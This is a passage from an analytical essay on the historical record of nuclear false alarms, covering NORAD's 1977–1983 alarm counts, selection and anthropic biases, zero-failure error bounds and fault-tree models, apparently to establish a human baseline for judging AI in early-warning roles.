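Baum and colleagues' model helps explain why closeness is so hard to score. In it, every nuclear-armed state has an inclination to use its weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination must cross before the state attacks. How close an incident came would then be the smallest gap between the two. Nobody can measure either, so historians have to guess at both from what people said and did. In one account of the incident on the submarine B-59, the captain crossed his own threshold and Arkhipov stopped him, but in another he never crossed it. Baum and colleagues don't keep entirely to their own rule against judging closeness, since the same paper makes the contested claim that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons in 1995.

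Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether an incident was close. Lewis and colleagues count the failed chip of June 1980 as a case of near nuclear use. Borning, a critic of computerised warning, thought that the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, and said that most reviewers agreed. People who focus on how absurd the fault was will think the incident closer than people who count the safeguards that still stood between the fault and a launch. Political scientists have similar disagreements about whole crises. In the exchange *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019), both sides accept that there are different sorts of nuclear crisis but disagree about how to classify a given one.

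The collections are not independent of one another. Baum and colleagues drew on both of the earlier ones, and all of these researchers relied on the same few histories, so an error in one source can end up in several lists. For example, Lewis and colleagues attribute the November 1979 alarm to an exercise tape, and Baum and colleagues say a technician loaded it by mistake, but the tape story is doubtful.

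Better evidence can also change how a case is classified. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons. According to later eyewitness testimony, the defence minister proposed a demonstration of Israel's nuclear capability and Meir refused. Depending on which account a researcher used, the same episode would be recorded as a leader preparing for nuclear use or refusing it. Baum and colleagues also conclude that a report of a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine near the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971 probably came from a misunderstanding of the term "nuclear submarine", which often means only that the submarine has a nuclear engine.

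### Luck or competence

The dispute over how close these incidents came to nuclear use rests on a disagreement about what a good outcome proves. In the usual story, as Weiner (2023) describes it, deterrence "fails safe": cooler heads prevail, technical safeguards work, and leaders choose not to launch. The alternative view is that the good outcomes were coincidences. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, a member of the Chatham House team, has made the fullest case for this view. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and that people have failed to learn from past crises how little control they had.

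Writers in this tradition call a good outcome lucky only if it depended on things that no procedure had arranged. Arkhipov may have shown excellent judgement on B-59, but he was only travelling on that submarine, and the Soviet navy had not put him there to calm its captain. So an incident can involve both good judgement and luck. This matters a great deal for a human baseline, because the crew in the next incident may not include someone like Arkhipov.

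Several people close to these decisions have credited luck. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, lists General George Lee Butler, the last commander of Strategic Air Command, and Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, who argued against the role of luck in that crisis until later in life. They knew things that outsiders did not, but they had lived through the events only once and couldn't know how often a similar crisis would end badly. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose history of American nuclear accidents is a main source for the pessimists, gave luck some of the credit for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis but didn't want to overstate its role.

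The reply is that restraint explains this record better than luck does. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, points out that no nuclear weapons have been used since 1945, despite countless crises and even wars involving nuclear-armed states, and that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis. One escape might be luck, but a long series of them suggests that the people in charge have been careful with weapons that could destroy their own countries.

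If each of Tertrais's 49 episodes had independently carried a 10% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all of them would have been 0.9<sup>49</sup>, or about 0.6%, so the average risk was very probably lower than 10%. At 1% per episode, the chance of avoiding it would have been about 61%, and at 0.1%, about 95%. The record of restraint is therefore nearly useless for choosing between 1% and 0.1%. The strength of the evidence against a 10% risk also depends on the list used. With the 13 cases of Lewis and colleagues, a 10% risk per case would still leave a 25% chance of no nuclear use.

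If each episode carried a 1% risk of nuclear use, there would be some truth both in the view that people were competent and in the view that they were lucky. They would have handled 99% of such episodes without nuclear use, but the world would still have run a 39% risk of at least one nuclear attack.

If most of the incidents were as far from nuclear use as Tertrais thinks, hardly anyone in them came close to a terrible decision. In that case, avoiding one took no special skill, so restraint is also weak evidence of competence. Lewis and colleagues have the opposite problem. The more often they credit an individual's judgement with preventing disaster, the less of the outcome they can attribute to luck, unless they can show that a different person would have acted differently.

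Officials look worse in direct tests than in the record of restraint. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The study tested how people judge uncertainty without the second sensor and colleagues that warning officers can consult, so it doesn't show that warning crews accept too many false alarms. But it is a reason not to assume that people must be good judges of evidence just because they have never started a nuclear war.

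### What keeps an alarm out of the record

Governments control most of what anyone can learn about false alarms. According to Borning, the Pentagon said it would not have made the American failures public if hints of them had not leaked to the press. Leaks are more likely when an alarm has visible effects, as in June 1980, when about a hundred bomber crews started their engines. An alarm that an officer checks against a second screen and dismisses in 20 seconds is less likely to leak. Secrecy therefore hides many of the quickest human successes, which makes people look worse than they are, although it also hides mistakes that had no outward effect, which makes them look better. There are probably far more hidden successes than hidden mistakes, but a few hidden mistakes could matter more.

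Time doesn't reliably solve this. Lewis and colleagues complain that American agencies still classify too much, and that they reclassify as well as declassify.

The American record is still much the best. When Borning published his article in 1987, he had been unable to find out whether the Soviet warning system had ever failed in a similar way. A paper on accidental nuclear war by a member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences discussed the American failures but mentioned no Soviet ones. A count made in 1987 of known Soviet false alarms of this kind would have missed Petrov's, which had happened more than three years earlier and is now the most famous in the world.

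A count of Chinese incidents today might be wrong in the same way. Lewis and colleagues found no reported case of near inadvertent use in China, and they say North Korea's command and control is the least known of all. They warn against taking this as evidence of safety. For India and Pakistan, they describe whole crises but no alarm in a warning centre, and even basic facts come from political rivals. Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister during the Kargil conflict with India in 1999, later said he learned from President Bill Clinton that his own army had moved nuclear warheads. Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who later overthrew him, maintained that Sharif had known all about the incursion that started the conflict.

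Uneven secrecy biases comparisons between countries, because open countries look more reckless than secretive ones. Baum and colleagues expect their list to include a relatively large share of American incidents, since the United States is relatively transparent and well researched. A baseline for judging alarms is therefore based largely on American officers who had satellites, radars, several command posts and working telephones between them. It probably overstates how well people would judge alarms in a country with fewer sensors, or with a rival's missiles only minutes away, although there is no public data to check this.

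Organisations also have reasons to keep near misses quiet. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan argued that the military organisations that control nuclear weapons learn less from accidents than they should, partly because people who report a mistake expect to be punished. Lewis and colleagues point out that airlines depend on open analysis of accidents to keep the public's confidence, whereas governments withhold their assessments of nuclear risk. After a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, the French defence ministry at first said that its submarine had hit a submerged object, probably a container.

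Even in the United States, known violations can be far fewer than actual ones. In 2013 the Air Force punished a missile officer for sleeping on duty with the blast door open. The officer admitted doing it before without getting caught, and others told the Associated Press that it happened more often than the two documented cases suggested. Hidden mistakes make people look more reliable than they are. But when an organisation can't hide a mistake, it often prefers to blame an individual rather than its own equipment or procedures. This makes operators look worse and the rest of the system look better, so the effect on the baseline depends on whether the baseline is one person or the whole organisation.

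Journalists and film-makers also prefer stories in which one person defies a machine or a superior and turns out to be right. They are less interested in three officers on a conference call who compare their screens and agree that nothing is happening, even if most alarms end that way. This preference makes individuals look more skilled than they are and hides how much colleagues and procedures contribute. It can also make disobedience look safer than it is, because people who broke the rules and made matters worse have little reason to give interviews.

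The hero stories leave out cases in which a person dismisses a correct warning from a machine. One such case comes from before the nuclear age. On the morning of December 7, 1941, army radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took their call told them not to worry, because he assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California. They were Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor, and he had no way of knowing that he was making a historic mistake. The nuclear record can't contain a case like this, because no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place.

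Hindsight makes us judge people in the recorded cases too kindly if they disbelieved the alarm and too harshly if they took it seriously. Once we know that an alarm was false, the reasons for doubting it look much stronger than the reasons for believing it. An officer who dismissed the alarm on a coin toss would look as wise as one who had checked every sensor. An officer who sent crews to their aircraft may look jumpy, even if that was a sensible precaution on the evidence available.

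It also makes calm accounts easier to believe. Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD's headquarters during the alarm of November 1979, told a Senate hearing in 1982 that "panic broke out" and that six minutes had seemed like hours. Harold Brown reported in a memorandum to President Carter that officers at other command posts noticed within a minute that something was wrong. Both accounts could be true, since they describe different places. But Percy's is more worrying for anyone estimating how well frightened people judge evidence, and it is much less well known.

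Hindsight can also exaggerate danger. A writer who knows how destructive a nuclear war would have been may treat every fault as the first step towards one, even when many more steps would have had to follow. This makes the person who caused the fault look more careless than they were, and the person who noticed it more heroic.

### A thousand invented alarms

Selection can produce a record that contains no information about how accurate people or machines are. Imagine a warning centre that has 1,000 alarms over several decades, all of them false. Software screens each alarm first and correctly dismisses most of them. When it reports an attack, a routine check, such as a call to a radar site, usually shows that the report is false. The few remaining alarms go to an officer, who either accepts or rejects the software's report. If the officer accepts it, a conference of senior officers later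 catches the mistake, and the incident stays secret. The public therefore hears only about the alarms in which an officer overruled the software.

The table has three versions of this warning centre, with very different machines and officers.

| | Good machine, good officers | Very good machine, poor officers | Poor machine, perfect officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software correctly dismisses the alarm | 900 | 980 | 100 |
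| Software reports an attack, routine check settles it | 90 | 4 | 892 |
| Officer rejects the software's report | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Officer wrongly accepts the software's report | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of alarms the software judged correctly | 90% | 98% | 10% |
| Share of their cases the officers judged correctly | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Cases the public hears about | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| In those cases, officer right | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
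| In those cases, software right | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

A historian who had only the public cases would find in all three versions that people were always right and machines were always wrong. The rule for what becomes public guarantees this result. Every alarm was false, so any officer who rejected a report of attack was right and the software that made the report was wrong. Having 800 cases of this kind instead of eight wouldn't change the percentages.

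Suppose an engineer offers new software that correctly dismisses 99% of false alarms. In the second version of the centre, the officers are right only half the time and the old software 98% of the time. But the new software looks worse than people when it is compared with the public record, in which people are right every time.

The opposite bias would arise if the centre recorded only alarms that began with an operator's mistake. People would appear to have caused every alarm, and a reader might conclude that the centre should remove its operators. Collections of AI failures have a similar problem because they seldom include the occasions when the AI worked.

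Real records are less extreme than this. The public also knows of human errors, such as the lost Norwegian notice, and of cases that were resolved by procedure rather than by a hero. But the example shows that a researcher has to know how many alarms there were in total, and what made some of them public, before calculating any success rate from near misses. The total is the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which an error could have happened. None of the three collections includes it, and a list of incidents could not provide it.

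### Wars that would have left nobody to count

Secrecy is one reason events are missing from the record. Another is that a nuclear war might have killed the people who would have recorded it. Anyone who studies the Cold War's false alarms would find that none led to general war, whether the risk had been large or small. This is an observation selection effect, a selection bias that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to record them.

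Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the resulting error could be. Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens during some past period, and *Q* the probability that humanity survives it. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe is in our past is, by Bayes's rule,

P(catastrophe | we exist) = *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

In Ćirković and colleagues' example, the catastrophe has a probability *P* of 0.5, and the probability *Q* that people survive it is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, the catastrophe would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets that escaped gives 550 where someone can look back at history. About 9% of these (50 of 550) have the catastrophe in their past. People who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As *Q* approaches zero, the factor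 grows without limit, because a catastrophe that nobody survives can't appear in anybody's history. Ćirković and colleagues call the part of history that we could not have observed the anthropic shadow.

"Anthropic Shadow" argues that the historical record understates the risk of disasters that would have left no one to record them. It mainly covers natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Baum and colleagues apply the idea to nuclear war and suggest that the real risk is higher than the record implies. If they are right, the record makes whoever handled the alarms, whether people, machines or both, look more reliable than they were.

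For nuclear war, though, the size of the underestimate depends heavily on *Q*. A general war in 1983 would have killed an enormous number of people but probably not everyone. If there was an 80% chance that historians would still have been around to count false alarms afterwards, and *P* stays at 0.5, the formula gives about 44% instead of 9%, and the underestimate shrinks from a factor of 5.5 to about 1.1. The 80% figure is invented, but the shadow is large only if a war would very probably have left no one to study the record.

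The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts that there are catastrophes we could not discover in our past, but denies that this biases our estimates as survivorship bias does. In the example with the planets, we were told at the start that the risk was 50%, so we had no need to estimate it from history. For someone who doesn't know the risk, our survival is evidence too, because it is more likely if the risk is low.

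Suppose there have been ten dangerous alarms, and each could have led to a war that left no survivors. Careful officers would have let an alarm lead to such a war 5% of the time, careless ones 20% of the time, and before looking at history we think the two equally likely. The chance of surviving all ten alarms is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, about 60%, with careful officers, and 0.8<sup>10</sup>, about 11%, with careless ones. Survivors should therefore think it about 85% likely that the officers were careful, because 60 / (60 + 11) is about 0.85. The record is evidence even though survivors would find ten successes out of ten in either case. Similarly, someone who survives a game of Russian roulette has reason to suspect that the gun wasn't loaded, even though they couldn't have concluded anything if they had died.

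This seems right, and it means that people can't dismiss the long absence of nuclear war just because they had to be alive to notice it. But it gives only modest support to the human side, because the calculation assumed that there were ten dangerous alarms and that only the officers stood between them and a war. If there were only two, survival would be about 90% likely with careful officers and 64% likely with careless ones, and the survivors could be only about 59% sure that their officers were careful. If radars and telephone calls were the main reason war was avoided, the officers deserve only part of the credit. Thomas's objection also doesn't address secrecy, embarrassment or the taste for heroes, which hide alarms that did happen. NORAD kept count of some of the alarms.

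## Complete alarm logs and the error rates they support

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, prints a count of American alarms from 1977 to 1983 that NORAD supplied in a letter. The count doesn't depend on leaks, memoirs or which incidents make good stories. It includes routine alarms as well as frightening ones, so it provides the exposure data that collections of near misses lack.

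| Year | Routine conferences | Evaluated alarms | Threat assessment conferences | Missile attack conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 | 0 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 | 0 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 | 0 |

Officers held about seven routine conferences a day. They held these when a sensor picked up something that was neither threatening nor ambiguous, or when someone moved or reset a sensor. In an evaluated alarm, they conferred because a detection might threaten North America. Hart and Goldwater had already published the same figures for 1979, and their figures for the first half of 1980 are consistent with the full-year totals. Both sets came from NORAD, so the match shows that the figures were copied correctly but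 doesn't confirm that NORAD's count was right.

The number of evaluated alarms rose sixfold in seven years, while threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. Marsh attributes the rise partly to more sensitive sensors and more Soviet missile tests, and partly to new criteria for calling a conference. The rules for the higher conferences changed too. Budura (1980), in the Pentagon talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, noted that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had redefined the emergency conferences after the alarms of June 1980. By the time Marsh wrote, NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site couldn't confirm a launch. The same fault might therefore have counted as a threat assessment conference in 1979 and as an ordinary evaluated alarm in 1982, so the end of these conferences doesn't by itself show that the officers or their machines had become much better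 at their work. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command whom the National Security Archive cites, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but didn't trigger alert measures.

### What set off the six conferences

Marsh treats all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and says that in each case the sensor site had no sign of a launch. Declassified documents contradict her on at least two of the conferences.

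In March 1980, the Soviet navy fired several submarine missiles during training from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. American computers calculated a "fan" for each missile, the area in which it might come down, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers called a threat assessment conference, which ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The sensors had detected real missiles, and the officers had to judge where those missiles were going. Odom thought the officers might have managed without the conference but had been prudent to call it.

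In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would hit the sea 150 nautical miles offshore. The duty officer at the Pentagon decided against a higher-level conference because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The usual explanation, which Hart and Goldwater also give, is that the radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made a falling space object seem less likely, and that the cause might never be known. The senators wrote a year later and may have had better evidence, but the cause is less certain than most accounts suggest.

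Even the count of six conferences is uncertain. Marsh's table lists two threat assessment conferences for all of 1978, but Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, called the one on June 21 the third of the year. The Pentagon convened that conference, which lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake at a radar in North Dakota. Either NORAD's figure is too low, or Odom included a call that NORAD classified differently. A seventh conference would hardly affect the arithmetic, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the log as exact.

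The log has a larger gap for machine faults. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of this before June 1980. According to Budura's talking paper, a smaller version of the failed-chip alarm occurred on May 28, six days before the famous one. So the log is fairly complete for what the sensors detected but incomplete for faults between the sensors and the screens, which caused the two most serious alarms of the period.

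Six of the 999 evaluated alarms (0.6%) led to conferences. This is the rate at which alarms went up a level, not the officers' error rate, because some went up for good reasons. One conference concerned real missiles, and in June 1980 the duty officer called another mainly to make sure everyone knew the alarm was false. To estimate an error rate, we have to define an error more narrowly.

### What zero failures can prove

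Suppose a failure is a false alarm that leads to a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president. No such conference had taken place when Marsh wrote, so the observed failure rate is zero. The true rate is probably higher, and the record is consistent with that, since a process that fails once in 5,000 alarms will usually handle 999 without a failure.

Statisticians deal with this by asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

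(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

With 999 evaluated alarms and no failures in seven years, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% per alarm. The same period included only six threat assessment conferences, also without a failure, so the upper limit per conference is 39%.

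| Question | Trials | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often would an evaluated alarm lead to a missile attack conference? | 999 | 0.3% |
| How often would a threat assessment conference lead to a missile attack conference? | 6 | 39% |
| How often would a president order a launch after a false alarm had reached a missile attack conference? | 0 | 100% |

The first figure is the right baseline for replacing the whole warning process, because it covers everything that happens to an alarm, including the telephone calls and the checks against other sensors. The second is the right baseline for a machine that would advise senior officers once an alarm has become serious. The American log contains no trials of the president's decision, so we can't use it to rule out any failure rate for that decision. People who call the human record excellent are usually thinking of the whole warning process,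 while those who call it terrifying tend to be thinking of the president's decision.

A poorly chosen denominator can also make people look too reliable. Adding the 17,796 routine conferences would lower the limit to 0.016%, but nothing looked like a threat in thousands of them. Models of accidental war have produced similar confusion in the other direction. Marsh criticises a simulation by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey that counted every evaluated alarm as a false alarm. Marsh counted only the six that led to a threat assessment conference, so the simulation's definition gives more than 160 times as many false alarms.

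With 255 alarms a year, as in 1983, even a 0.3% failure rate would lead to a missile attack conference over a false alarm about three times every four years. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower, but we can't establish that from the log.

### Why the limits should be wider

The formula assumes that the alarms were independent tests, but they weren't. One faulty chip caused alarms on May 28, June 3 and June 6, 1980. Sunlight at a certain angle can trigger false alarms from the same satellite several days in a row, and once officers have recognised the pattern, the later alarms hardly test them. If the 999 alarms came in batches of ten, and every alarm in a batch had the same outcome, there were only about 100 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 3%.

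The alarms also varied in difficulty. Suppose 950 were easy enough for any trained officer and only 49 were hard. The upper limit on the error rate for the hard alarms, which are the ones that matter, is then about 6%. NORAD's counts don't show how many alarms were hard.

A more serious problem is that all the alarms happened in peacetime. Relations with the Soviet Union were often bad in these years, but no confrontation was comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, when American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert. In their *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”* (2013), Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler describe how a crisis would have changed the rules for judging alarms. They quote Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning other evidence that an attack was likely.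 Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, strategic intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough to produce such a warning.

According to Blair, NORAD would even have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. This rule would have made the same officers much more likely to mistake an ordinary breakdown for evidence of war. A failure rate from quiet years therefore can't be assumed to hold during a crisis, when a failure would be most dangerous.

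An AI program tested on peacetime data would have the same gap in its record, and if its designers gave it the crisis rule, it would apply that rule every time.

### How many trials a machine would need

A system needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure to bring the upper limit on its failure rate down to *p*. A program would therefore have to judge 999 alarms without a mistake to match the 0.3% limit, or about 1,600 if it made one mistake. It would need about 30,000 faultless trials to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 alarms, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million.

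At the 1983 rate, NORAD would take almost four years to supply 999 real alarms and nearly 120 years to supply 30,000. Engineers would have to use simulated alarms, and a computer could run a million of them quickly. But if the simulator produces sunlight, clouds and broken chips from a few dozen templates, the million trials may contain only a few dozen independent tests. A program could handle them all perfectly and still fail the first time it encountered something the simulator had left out, as the radar at Thule did with the moon.

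By the second denominator, a program that judged six difficult alarms correctly would match the human record of threat assessment conferences, in the sense that both would have an upper limit of 39% on the error rate. Six cases are too few to justify handing a nuclear warning system over to a program or to conclude that senior officers are reliable.

A program could match the limit from the log and still be much less reliable than people. If people fail once in 100,000 alarms and the program fails once in 1,000, both have a good chance of getting through 999 alarms without a failure. The log therefore sets a minimum standard for a new system but doesn't show how much better than that minimum people are.

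### The rule that never launches

A program that always reported no attack would have been right about all 999 evaluated alarms, with the same 0.3% upper limit on its error rate as NORAD. It would also have called no threat assessment conferences and sent no bomber crews to their aircraft. By every measure in the log, this program is at least as good as NORAD's people and machines, and by some it is better.

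A system that rejected every alarm would miss every real attack, but the log contains no real attacks. With zero trials, the upper limit on the rate of missed attacks is 100%. This weakens both the human baseline and any claim that an AI has beaten it by rejecting more false alarms.

Some parts of the other error, missing a real attack, can be measured. Odom (1978) pointed out in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* that American warning satellites recorded launches somewhere in the world almost every day, which gave the United States long experience of their reliability and sensitivity. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union alone was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. Analysts with access to the data could compare the satellite records with launches known from other sources to estimate how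 often the satellites miss one. That would be a good test of the satellites, but it wouldn't show whether officers would recognise an attack or whether a president would believe them.

Marsh thought they might not, because after decades without an attack, officers and presidents would find one almost unimaginable, and their hesitation could be disastrous. She also pointed out that once officers have decided that one alarm is false, a second alarm soon afterwards will seem to confirm that something is broken. That habit protects against repeated false alarms from a faulty chip, but it would also make officers more likely to dismiss a real attack that happened to follow a fault.

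Exercises can fill only part of this gap, because people who know they are in an exercise aren't deciding whether to start a nuclear war. The nearest thing to an unannounced test was the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's live screens in November 1979, which officers rejected because the real sensors had detected nothing. Testing whether officers would believe warnings of a real attack would require putting false signals into the sensors too. Such a test would be dangerous because officers couldn't distinguish it from a real attack.

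### One double false alarm in 19,500 years

Because the log contains so few serious alarms, researchers have used models to estimate what it can't show. Marsh modeled how often satellites and radars would give false alarms at the same time, since the rule of dual phenomenology requires both to detect an attack.

She starts from the six threat assessment conferences, which she treats as one false alarm a year. She assumes that false alarms arrive independently and at random, and that a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. An order to launch takes at least three minutes to carry out, so the two alarms must overlap by at least that long, which means that the second must begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that another false alarm begins within 27 minutes of a given one is

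27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.000051.

With one false alarm a year, Marsh calculates that two would coincide about once in 19,500 years. For submarine missiles, which leave only nine minutes for the second alarm to begin, she gets once in 58,400 years. She considers these figures cautious because she counted any two false alarms, even from the same kind of sensor.

The result depends heavily on launch policy. If the United States were willing to launch after an alarm from only one kind of sensor, and the president always did so, Marsh's lower bound on the expected time until an accidental war would fall from about 19,500 years to one year, even with the same officers and sensors.

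It depends even more on the assumption of independence. The chip alarms of June 3 and June 6, 1980, were about three and a half days apart. If such alarms arrived at random, once a year on average, the chance of a second one so soon would be about 1%. The second alarm came because the fault that caused the first was still there.

Reliability engineers allow for common-cause failure with a number called the beta factor, the share of failures in which one cause defeats both safeguards. If β is the share of false alarms that appear on both kinds of sensor because of a shared fault, and there is one false alarm a year, then

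double false alarms per year ≈ β + 1/19,500.

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause (β) | Expected wait for a double false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 19,500 years |
| 0.1% | about 950 years |
| 1% | about 100 years |
| 10% | about 10 years |
| 39% | about 2.5 years |

Even if only one false alarm in a thousand had a shared cause, the wait would be 20 times shorter. The last row uses the zero-failure formula, which gives a 95% upper limit of 39% on β if none of the six alarms had a shared cause that affected both kinds of sensor. The evidence Marsh had is therefore compatible with a wait of about two and a half years, or 19,500 years, or anything in between. She got her long estimate by assuming that β is zero, which the log doesn't show.

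A shared cause can also lie in the computers that process data from both kinds of sensor. In November 1979, officers caught an error there partly because some sensor data also reached them directly. An AI system that combined all the data into one assessment could remove that protection if it became the only source people consulted. It could also strengthen the protection by continuously comparing the direct data with the processed version. Whether β goes up or down depends on where in the system engineers put the AI.

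Real missiles are another shared cause. Satellites can detect a test launch by its hot exhaust and radars by its echo, so dual phenomenology offers little protection when officers misjudge where a real missile is going, as they might have done in March 1980. A test could also coincide with a computer fault, as the Future of Life Institute's article suggests. With 55 Soviet tests a year, the chance that one begins during a given half-hour false alarm is about 1 in 320. At one such false alarm a year, a coincidence would occur about once in 320 years, roughly 60 times as often as Marsh's pair of false alarms. Marsh's calculation omits these coincidences, though most would be harmless because the test missile would usually be heading somewhere else.

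### A fault tree for inadvertent war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a more complete model of how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use for nuclear power plants, with the disaster at the top and the events that could cause it below. If several events must all happen, the analyst joins them with AND and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several events would be enough, the analyst joins them with OR and, if they are rare, adds their probabilities.

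In quiet times, Barrett and colleagues' main path to war has three steps. A false alarm must be serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers must then promote it to a missile attack conference, and leaders must decide to launch. If *r* is the number of such alarms a year, then

launches per year = *r* × P(promotion) × P(launch | promotion).

The NORAD log provides the data for *r*, but not for the last factor, the probability *p* that leaders launch after a missile attack conference. For quiet times, Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which they treat as equivalent to a missile attack conference in which the leaders decided not to launch. They start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on this case with Bayes's rule. The resulting distribution, 2(1 − *p*), favors low probabilities and has an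 average of 33%. About 90% of it lies between 2.5% and 78%, so this factor alone spreads the final answer over a thirtyfold range.

The average rests on this single, poorly documented event. If we leave it out because no one knows whether Boris Yeltsin seriously considered a launch, the average rises to 50%. Barrett and colleagues found no relevant cases for a crisis, so there they use the full range from 0 to 100%. They acknowledge how little data they had, and they run a version of the model in which leaders would never launch on a false alarm in quiet times. But someone who sees only the final probability might not realise that much of it reflects ignorance of how leaders would behave.

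The tree has a separate branch for crises, where an evaluated alarm counts as a serious warning if officers can't resolve it in time. In the appendix, Barrett and colleagues put the average time to resolve an alarm at one to six minutes, most likely three and a half. Their most likely values for the time available to the United States in a crisis are about 20 minutes for land-based missiles and just over three for submarine missiles. If resolution times follow an exponential distribution with an average of three and a half minutes, so that most alarms are resolved quickly and a few take much longer, about 0.3% of alarms that look like land-based missiles would remain unresolved when time ran out, compared with about 40% of those that look like submarine missiles.

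In a 30-day crisis with alarms at the 1983 rate, officers would face about 21 alarms. If all of them looked like land-based missiles, there would be roughly a 6% chance that any would remain unresolved. If all of them looked like submarine missiles, about eight would probably remain unresolved. These figures are a rough illustration, but they suggest that AI might help by resolving alarms faster. A program that was as accurate as the officers and halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm would cut the unresolved share of apparent submarine attacks from about 40% to 16%.

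Barrett and colleagues also assume that Russian warning works much like the American system, because they had no Russian log. The American counts for 1977 to 1983 therefore directly support only half of their two-country model. Five years later, Baum and Barrett worked with Robert de Neufville on the larger model of nuclear war that comes with the list of 60 incidents. This time they gave no probabilities, explaining that estimates would require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken.

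### Estimating human error task by task

In human reliability analysis, practitioners break a job into small tasks, look up or estimate an error probability for each, adjust it for the conditions, and combine the results. The method began with work on nuclear weapons assembly at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, and the nuclear power industry later adopted it. It is attractive here because it is meant to provide a human error rate for situations that have never occurred.

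One widely used version, known as HEART, starts from a table of generic tasks. A routine, highly practised task that people perform quickly has a basic error probability of 2%. A complex task that needs a high level of understanding has one of 16%. The analyst then multiplies this by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely. A shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11, and the analyst decides what proportion *A* of the full effect applies:

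error probability = basic probability × [(11 − 1) × *A* + 1].

Suppose an analyst applies this to a warning officer. NORAD's crews conferred about seven times a day, so the analyst might class judging an alarm as a routine task. Applying a tenth of the time effect would then give 2% × 2 = 4%, and applying four tenths would give 10%. If the analyst classed the task as complex, the same two choices would give 32% and 80%. All four estimates are defensible, and the highest is 20 times the lowest.

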